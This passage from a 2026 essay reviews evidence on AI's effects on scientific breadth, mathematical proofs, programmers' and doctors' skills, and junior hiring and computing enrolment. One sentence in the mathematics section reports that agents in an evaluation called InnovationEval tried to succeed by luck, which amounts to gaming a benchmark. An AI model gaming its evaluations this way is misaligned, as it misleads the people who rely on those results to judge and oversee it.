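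So far, this doesn't seem to have narrowed whole fields. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they measured how much the terms in any two papers differed on average. This difference stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in the health and life sciences, and fell faster after 2022, but most of the drop came from standard passages on topics like licensing and authors' roles. When the researchers removed 105 of these stock phrases, the trend became much steadier.

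Computer science narrowed at an almost constant rate from 2015, slowing slightly since 2021. The narrowing began long before ChatGPT, as researchers gathered around deep learning and later generative AI. AI narrowed the field because it attracted researchers as a subject, not because it suggested the same ideas to everyone. This matters for AI research because when a field concentrates on one family of methods, fewer people explore alternatives that might replace it.

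The two studies can both be right, since papers that use AI can cover a narrower range of topics while whole fields stay as broad as before. Both also provide little evidence about today's agents. Most of the years Hao and colleagues studied came before large language models, and the methods they count as AI include principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old. Bekkerman and colleagues had only three years of papers after ChatGPT's release, when many scientists were using it mainly to write.

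Narrower research could still be more original. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) analysed more than a million papers and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. However, their measure combines novelty with citations, and AI papers get more citations anyway. Papers that used AI as a ready-made tool did best at combining existing ideas in unusual ways, and less well at introducing new concepts.

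The effect could also reverse as models improve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a theory by Gans in which AI fills gaps between things scientists already know. Weak AI makes it easier to work on familiar topics, so scientists stay with them, but once AI is capable enough, they explore less familiar ones. The theory doesn't specify how capable AI must be, but its recent record in mathematics suggests that it may already be capable enough in that field.

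### Why mathematics is different

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

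In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI only speeds up safe, incremental work.

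These proofs are results in themselves, because a correct proof of a famous conjecture settles the question whether or not anyone understands it. By contrast, an app still has to find users, and a drug candidate still has to work in patients.

Mathematicians can also check results unusually quickly and exactly. To test a prediction about a protein, a biologist has to make the protein and try it in a living system. A mathematician can give a formal proof to a computer, which accepts it only if every step follows. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. An AI system can therefore try thousands of approaches and quickly discard the failures. It also can't succeed by luck, as the agents in InnovationEval tried to do.

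Choosing the problem was also easy. Mathematicians had agreed for generations that the Riemann hypothesis was important, so deciding that it was worth proving took no research judgment. The number of famous conjectures is limited, and solving them provides little evidence of whether AI can pose important new ones.

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and biology. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can test their hypotheses "without leaving the digital environment", though they still need computing power, good data and good benchmarks. Full training runs are also slow, and a benchmark is much easier to game than a proof checker.

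## Do people lose skill, or fail to gain it, when AI does the work?

The output gains described so far are those of people working with AI. To find out what those people can do alone, researchers have to test them without it. Most such experiments last an hour or two and study learning. There is less evidence about experts losing skills they already had, and the best of it comes from fields other than software.

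### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the work of an AI company. The 52 participants were programmers who used Python every week and had tried AI coding tools, but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Programmers routinely learn new libraries in their jobs. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

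After a warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. The first was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the second was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could.

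Both groups then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether people could find errors in code, work out what code does and explain the library's main concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because people can easily look up syntax.

The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. With this gap, the average person without AI would outscore about three-quarters of the AI group. But each group had only 26 people, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter as large to nearly twice as large.

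The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The time limit may have shrunk a real difference, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. The median person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median person with AI ran into one. Some of these errors appear only when a programmer has misunderstood how Trio works, so fixing them teaches the ideas the quiz tested. Debugging is also the skill a person needs when an agent's code fails.

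In the first pilot, 35% of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In a later pilot with 20 people, AI did save a significant amount of time, and the gap in quiz scores was more than twice as large as in the main trial. Several people in that pilot who worked without AI struggled with ordinary Python syntax, so the main trial included syntax hints.

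### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings to see how people used the assistant, and found six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
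| Iterative AI debugging | repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation, then comprehension | had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The 12 in the top three rows averaged about 33%. These averages are not enough to conclude that AI does no harm as long as people ask it for explanations.

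The trial can't establish that the way people used the assistant caused the differences in their scores. Shen and Tamkin decided at random who got the assistant, so the groups with and without it should have been similar in ability and motivation, but people chose for themselves how to use it. A programmer who already understands this style of programming can ask a good conceptual question, and might have scored 65% without help. Someone who is lost may keep pasting in error messages, which could explain why the debugging group was the slowest and lowest-scoring. Anthropic says the analysis does not show a causal link. The highest score, 86%, comes from only two people.

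People who retyped the assistant's code by hand took longer than people who pasted it, but scored about the same on the quiz. If that comparison is fair, extra effort has to go into thinking about the code to help people learn.

### When an agent writes the code

A better test would randomly assign some people an assistant that explains things but leaves the coding to them. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, did something close to this with 54 computer science students. Some worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that helped only with syntax and gave generic snippets of up to five lines. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

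The students built a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. They then answered questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it. Finally, everyone had to add features to the game, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

The agent users finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on comprehension. They did only slightly better at adding features, even though they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well each student's first version worked, the chatbot users were better at extending theirs.

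Only seven students approved the agent's edits file by file. They got about 78% of the questions right, compared with about 62% for those who just typed the next prompt and let the edits through. They still scored below the chatbot group's average, even though they tended to know more about web programming beforehand. Kessel and Wickens found a similar gap between people who steered a system and people who watched it.

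The study measured how well students understood one program, not a lasting skill. The students didn't know they would be asked questions about it, and may have seen no reason to study code they would never use again. An engineer who has to maintain an agent's code has more reason to read it. But the students who used the agent rated their own understanding lower than the chatbot group rated theirs, and still preferred an agent for new tasks.

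### Giving up sooner

People may also try less hard after they get used to AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers, so they only had to ask. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

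| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because people who were bad at fractions could get the answers from the assistant. The group without AI therefore ended up with stronger members. The second experiment screened people with a short test before giving anyone AI. The gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping was no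 longer statistically significant.

Using a chatbot for 15 minutes can't make an adult forget fractions. The people without AI had just done 11 or 12 practice problems alone, so some of the gap may be because the AI group missed that warm-up. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI also changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They tested people immediately, so the effect might fade within a day or build up over months of use. Participants' pay also didn't depend on their answers, so they had less reason to keep going than a researcher with a failing experiment.

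How people used the assistant seemed to matter in the second fraction experiment too. Most of them (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done similarly well on the first test, so the difference is less likely to be only one of ability, though people still chose how to use the assistant.

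*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. But their improvement depended more on how much reasoning they did themselves than on how often they asked. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found, in two studies of problem-solving games, that people who explained their thinking to the AI tended to do better alone, while people who requested solutions tended to do worse.

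### When AI improves learning

Other experiments have found that AI leaves people better at working alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

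The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students. The researchers asked instructors in subjects such as statistics and machine learning to design AI tools for their own classes. Some built tutors that questioned students before helping them, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools immediately and which would wait a term, then compared how much exam scores in the two groups had changed since earlier years. The exams did not allow AI, and most were on paper.

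Scores rose by 0.26 or 0.32 standard deviations, depending on whether the analysis used class averages or individual students. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero. Students in the other classes could presumably use ChatGPT on their own, so the trial doesn't compare AI with no AI. The instructors with AI tools had also put work into redesigning their courses, with technical support from the researchers, and some of the improvement could have come from that.

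Human tutors can also supervise the AI. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi report a trial with 165 pupils at British secondary schools. A Google model drafted messages to pupils, and tutors revised them before sending. Pupils who received these messages later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils whose tutors had no AI.

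Many trials find that using AI makes little difference to learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises one in which 69 novice programmers, aged 10 to 17, had ten sessions with or without OpenAI's early Codex model. The AI group did far better during practice, by 1.67 standard deviations. On a test without AI, the two groups scored almost the same, and a week later the AI group may have been slightly ahead. Using AI did not measurably reduce what these novices learned, which is hard to reconcile with Shen and Tamkin's result. The novices had far longer to learn, which may explain the difference.

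The design of an AI tool probably affects how well people learn with it, but nobody has established which features matter, and trials comparing AI that gives answers with AI that gives guidance have had mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, in which unrestricted AI improved pupils' practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A tutor designed to support learning largely removed the harm. But in a trial by Franco and colleagues, neither unrestricted nor guided AI made a detectable difference to exam scores, and the guided group's estimate was slightly lower than the unrestricted group's. Li and colleagues say their trial was too small to detect differences between the tools.

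An AI company is a less favourable setting for learning than a classroom. Lecturers want their students to learn and can withhold answers, whereas a company usually wants the finished code. Coding agents such as Claude Code offer a learning mode, but an engineer with a deadline has little reason to switch it on.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Researchers can only study skill decay in people who already had the skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 doctors at four endoscopy centres in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres had introduced an AI system that flags possible adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, during an examination. The doctors had it on some days and worked without it on others.

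The study compares only examinations done without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the AI system arrived, and in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%) in the three months after. The drop is 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. This matters because a missed adenoma can become cancer.

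AI may not have caused the drop. Nobody assigned the system to doctors or centres at random, and the review lists seasonal variation, a different mix of patients and other changes over time as possible explanations. Patients could also have differed between days with and without AI. If staff tended to book higher-risk patients on AI days, doctors would find fewer adenomas on the other days without having lost any skill. Adjusting for other recorded factors did not remove the difference, but it can't account for unrecorded ones.

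Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. After they began using the AI system, the 19 doctors still did about 34 examinations each without it in three months. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* quotes the study's authors saying that continuous exposure to AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. If they are right, the doctors were paying less attention when they worked without AI, and their performance might recover if they stopped using it entirely.

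A Norwegian trial suggests that less experienced doctors might perform better with AI without gaining lasting skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these changes was statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was no different from their rate before AI.

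Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. But AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors even while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors had also gained about 17 months of experience between the first phase and the last, which might have improved their performance enough to hide a loss from using AI.

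The two studies also counted different types of growths, and the Norwegian results don't rule out a modest decline. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm that AI erodes doctors' skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2026 paper on AI and human judgment, calls the Polish result contested.

It considers aviation a better-established case. Research there has found that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. This is worrying for AI research, because typing code is the manual part of the job, while diagnosing failures and choosing the next step take research judgment.

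### Accountants who forgot

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied an IT services firm whose accountants had relied on software for more than a decade. The software, which involved no AI, automated the accounting for fixed assets such as equipment. When managers decided to drop it, the accountants found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that this caused major problems for clients.

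Nobody seems to have noticed the loss while the software was working. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on cognitive automation, attributes the loss to complacency among both workers and the organisation. As people relied more on automation, they became less aware of what it was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and assessed its output less carefully. A survey might therefore have missed the problem, because people who no longer do a task rarely find out that they can't do it.

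Losing a skill that nobody needs is a normal result of new technology. According to *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, the danger arises when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand. An engineer who approves an agent's code is in this position if the company still expects them to fix the code when it fails.

The case covers a single firm and includes no test of what the accountants could do before the software arrived. Over a decade, some people who knew the old procedures had presumably left, and newer staff may never have learned them. The case could therefore combine lost skills, skills never gained, and the loss of knowledge that the firm once held collectively, all with the same result for clients.

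The 2018 study also examined how the employees and the firm recovered. But relearning a documented accounting procedure is probably easier than relearning how to debug a system that agents have since rewritten.

### How far does this apply to AI researchers?

Shen and Tamkin's trial may understate the effect on people who use today's agents. Participants used GPT-4o in a chat window, so they had to put their questions into words and decide what to do with the answers. Agents require less input from their users, and Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less with them. Balepur and colleagues' results support this, but their study compared an agent with a restricted chatbot and used GPT-4.1, which is also an old model by now.

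The trial may also overstate the effect on learning. The participants had no need for Trio once the hour was over, while an engineer who will work with a library for a year has a reason to learn it. Newer models may explain code better than GPT-4o did. Someone who learns less on the first project might catch up by the fifth, and a single quiz a few minutes after the task can't detect that.

None of these experiments tested research judgment. The Trio quiz covered engineering knowledge. Endoscopists look for a known kind of growth, which a pathologist can then confirm, whereas a researcher who chooses the wrong project may not find out for a year. Judgment could hold up better than coding skill, because people who direct agents still make many decisions about what to try. But it could weaken if researchers acquired much of it through the debugging that agents now do.

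The accountants also had longer to lose their skills. They had more than ten years, whereas even the earliest users of Claude Code have had less than two, and many of them still wrote code by hand for part of that time.

Studies that follow people for longer have mostly measured something other than skill. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 95 answered both times. Most said they spent less time writing code and put more of their effort into directing and correcting AI. Skills might decay under these conditions, but the paper doesn't report whether they did. The survey included questions about skill development, but the paper doesn't include the answers, which would in any case be the engineers' own impressions.

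*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and reports that their skills eroded as they came to rely on AI. The evidence is largely their reported confidence in solving problems and checking answers. But confidence can also fall because people have learned how often they were wrong, which would be an improvement.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested people without AI over four weeks. In three sessions, 67 people judged news items and discussed them with a chatbot. Their accuracy before the AI's help was 6.8 percentage points lower at the end of the study than at the start, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The participants hadn't become much better at judging news, and they may have become worse.

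Research on scientists hasn't answered this question either. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of PhD researchers, discusses how delegating tasks to AI might affect doctoral training but doesn't measure anyone's skill. No published study appears to have tracked the research skills of an AI laboratory's staff over time.

Such a study would be fairly simple to design. Once a year, a laboratory could give its researchers the logs of a few old failures, such as the SmolLM3 seed bug, and ask them to find the cause without AI. It could then compare those who had delegated most of their debugging with those who had delegated little. Recruiting participants may be harder, because METR had trouble getting programmers to work without AI, as did Shen and Tamkin.

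## Where will the next generation of researchers learn?

Today's experienced researchers learned to debug code and choose experiments before agents could do much of either. Newcomers will have to learn while agents do most of the work beginners used to do. How well they learn depends partly on how much research skill courses can teach and how much they have to learn from other people.

### How skill passes between people

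Codified knowledge, such as the definition of a loss function, is written down in a standard form so that others can learn it from a textbook or manual. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, mentorship and repeated exposure to real situations. The SmolLM3 team used tacit knowledge when it recognised a shuffling bug from a noisy loss curve.

New researchers usually acquire tacit knowledge through something like an apprenticeship. They begin with small tasks that others specify, such as rerunning an ablation with a different learning rate. When they get stuck, they ask a colleague, who may answer the question and then explain why they should have asked a different one. More experienced researchers correct their work. Over months or years, they see which ideas their seniors drop and why, and start to make such decisions themselves.

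Agents have taken over many of the small tasks. One employee at Anthropic described a project that Claude finished in a day or two with little help, and said they would have been "mildly impressed" if a junior colleague had come back with the same results. OpenAI calls its system a research intern, which is also a job in which people learn to do research. Agents also answer questions and correct work. At the software company that ordered a doubling of output, people began commenting on a much smaller share of their colleagues' code. People still choose which problems to work on, but they have usually learned to do that by going through the earlier stages.

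Small tasks also help to pay for a beginner's training. A company gains by hiring a beginner if

$$v + f > w + m$$

where *v* is the value of the beginner's work, *f* is what the company expects to gain later from having trained them, *w* is their pay and *m* is the cost of colleagues' time. Suppose pay is $100,000, colleagues' time costs $50,000, the work is worth $120,000 and the later gain is worth $40,000. The company comes out $10,000 ahead. If an agent can do the same tasks for $60,000, the beginner's work is worth no more than that, and the company would lose $50,000. AI could also reduce the cost of mentoring by answering routine questions, but in this example even free mentoring would only let the company break even.

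The later gain from training staff is uncertain because they can leave for a competitor. Each company can save money by hiring people others have trained, but if they all do so, the field runs short of trained people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that AI may already be automating the easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring entry-level staff.

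### Fewer questions between colleagues

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours, where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to work on improving its systems instead. Researchers also posted less in one of the company's main technical support channels. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people.

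Many of these questions were presumably routine, and a researcher who gets an answer in two minutes has more time for the experiment. OpenAI doesn't report whether the people who stopped asking were new or experienced, or whether they learn less now. But an agent's answer usually reaches only the person who asked, while other people can read the answers in a shared channel. A newcomer who follows such a channel for a year sees hundreds of problems they have never had themselves.

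*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) examines similar changes among the company's own engineers and researchers. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 people and interviewed 53 of them. About half of the survey responses came from posts in internal Slack channels, and the rest from messages to 207 people in 20 teams. The interviewees were the first to respond, so people with strong opinions about Claude were probably overrepresented. The responses weren't anonymous, which may have made staff reluctant to criticise their employer's product.

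Claude had become the first place many people took their questions. One employee said they asked far more questions than before, but took 80% to 90% of them to Claude. If someone went from asking colleagues ten questions a week to asking thirty in total, with 85% going to Claude, they would still take four or five to colleagues. About half reported no change in how their team collaborated. One senior engineer was sad that junior people came to ask questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

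Some employees felt they were losing what they learned by accident. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the person using it misses that learning. Another person feared that skipping the easy version of a task, where they would normally learn the method, would leave them struggling with a harder one. That fear applies especially to beginners, because agents tend to take over the easy versions first.

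Senior staff can draw on what they learned earlier. One said they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, and that a beginner would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving. A security engineer described a solution from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, "the kind of thing a very talented junior engineer might propose". A beginner might have accepted it, because recognising the danger takes experience.

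Others were less worried. One employee admitted that their engineering skills were atrophying but expected to recover them if needed. Another said that testing ideas more quickly had sped up their learning in some areas.

The survey took place when Claude Opus 4 was one of Anthropic's two best models, and more than half of respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. By 2026, some staff said that they no longer exchanged small favours and that on some days they no longer understood their own work. Anthropic chose which of these remarks to publish, so they don't show how common such experiences are.

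### Fewer openings for beginners

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied young workers using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%. The shortfall is therefore

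$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%.

The shortfall came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. This may be worse for the transfer of skill than layoffs, because someone who loses a junior job after two years has at least had some training.

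The most exposed occupations include accountants and receptionists as well as programmers, but figures for developers alone show a similar trend. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* that job postings for beginner software developers fell 27% in four years, while senior developers' pay jumped. According to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), software job listings in the United States have risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers has fallen 20%. Listings are weaker evidence than payrolls, because an employer can advertise a job without filling it.

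Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, found that employment in jobs that depend heavily on programming was still growing. They counted workers of all ages using a monthly government survey. After they allowed for slowdowns in the industries where programmers work, growth was about 3% a year slower than before ChatGPT. Employers seem to want more programmers but fewer beginners.

### AI, interest rates or over-hiring?

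*Looking for the Ladder*, an essay about an earlier version of the payroll study, argues that the fall began too early for AI to be the main cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet, who wrote it, are economists at Google, which sells AI. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March or April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the decline the study found among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT for companies. Postings for junior and senior jobs also fell roughly in parallel.

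They add that a general hiring freeze can look like falling demand for young workers. Imagine a profession with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 loses everyone who turns 26 and gains no one, so it shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

If interest rates caused the fall, it should reverse once borrowing gets cheaper. Rates stabilised and then fell, but the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between them.

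| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference, but the measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used government records that match employers with employees and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

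Adjusting for education halves the gap, so education is a more serious difficulty. The most exposed jobs often require a degree, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties, so employers may consider them less prepared. But if AI is best at the codified knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education also removes some of AI's own effect. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

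Over-hiring during the pandemic explains some of the fall. Technology employment expanded sharply in the early 2020s and has softened a little since, according to EPI's *Class of 2026*. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, so the other 17 can't be a simple return to normal.

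Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found similar results after excluding technology firms and computer occupations. This makes over-hiring in technology a less likely cause of the fall in other exposed jobs, but it provides little evidence about junior programmers, because the test excludes most of them.

Remote work may have weakened apprenticeship before agents did. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, points out that remote work can slow learning on the job, which gives employers less reason to hire young people. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work narrows the gap only slightly. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment weakened the link with AI much more in Lambert and Schindler's study, which used online professional profiles and job postings.

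The payroll data may also exaggerate the national trend. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in a large government survey, and the smaller gap could have been due to chance. Within professional, information and financial services, however, the gaps in the two sources were similar, at 23 and 21 points.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their paper, that they can't yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap. Interest rates and over-hiring seem to explain the early part of the fall better than AI does. AI is a more plausible cause of the gap's widening since 2025, when coding agents became able to do the small tasks that beginners once did.

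Openings for beginners could recover if cheaper software creates enough new demand. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that automation has historically made software cheaper and better, and that the resulting demand has created more jobs for developers. If AI halves the labour in each piece of software, employment rises as long as demand more than doubles. But the argument concerns the total number of developers, which could grow without more openings for beginners if companies meet the new demand with senior staff and agents.

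### Fewer computing students

Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while undergraduate enrolment overall rose slightly. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports these figures from the National Student Clearinghouse. Over two years, undergraduate programmes in the field have lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes 27%.

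The two-year figure implies that undergraduate enrolment fell by about 7% the year before, so the decline is getting faster. Enrolment counts students in every year of a degree, so a 12% drop in one year means that far fewer students started than finished, or that many left or changed subject.

The figures don't show why students are staying away. Press coverage blames AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, which is plausible, but students could react to those reports whether or not AI caused the losses. Computing was one of the fastest-growing fields until recently, so some of the fall may be a correction. Some students may have chosen mathematics or another subject that can also lead to AI research.

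The figures also do not show that there will be fewer good researchers. Most computing graduates never do AI research, and a weak job market may mainly deter people who wanted a secure programming job. The 27% fall in graduate enrolment is more relevant to research, but it includes master's students who plan to go into industry, and the number of international students also depends on visas. Smaller classes could help the students who remain, because fewer graduates would compete for each junior job.

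### Could newcomers start at a higher level?

A new engineer with several agents could plan a project, divide up the work and judge the results, which engineers once needed years of experience before they were allowed to do. A senior engineer in Anthropic's survey said AI tools were making junior engineers more productive and bolder in the projects they took on. Another employee said a cycle of building, meeting and revising that used to take a couple of weeks could now take a couple of hours. If people develop judgment by making decisions and seeing what happens, someone who finishes ten projects a year might learn faster than someone who finishes two.

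This works only if newcomers can tell which of their decisions were good. When an agent quietly repairs every failure, a newcomer may see that the project succeeded without learning that the original plan was poor. An experienced colleague might have explained the mistake, and Claude could too. Some employees said Claude already gives junior staff much of the coaching that senior engineers used to provide. But a newcomer has to know there was a mistake to ask about. Programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial also learned less on average when they had an AI assistant.

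In *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, a talk at a software conference, Allan (2026) argues that AI coding tools stunt junior developers' skills and threaten the supply of future technical leaders. The talk draws on studies by METR and Anthropic and offers more interpretation than new evidence.

Employers have so far hired fewer beginners, which gives some reason to doubt that beginners are already doing senior work. If they were, employers should be hiring more of them, because they cost less to employ than senior staff. But employers may be slow to notice what beginners can do.

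AI's effect on young people's employment may depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they use it to learn, check their work or refine a draft. Young people's employment fell in the first group, but there was no similar pattern in the second. AI companies started out closer to using AI to support people's own work, and have been moving towards handing over whole tasks as agents work alone for longer.

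There is very little direct evidence about new hires at AI laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI have described in detail how their staff use agents, but not how many beginners the companies hire or how long newcomers take to run a project alone. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether junior engineers who direct agents are also learning to lead research.

Doctoral students are in a somewhat different position, because a doctorate is supposed to produce a trained researcher as well as research. This gives supervisors a reason to let a student spend a month on something an agent could do in a day. But supervisors also need papers, and students compete for jobs partly on how much they publish. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that some theoretical computer scientists now want hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their own work.

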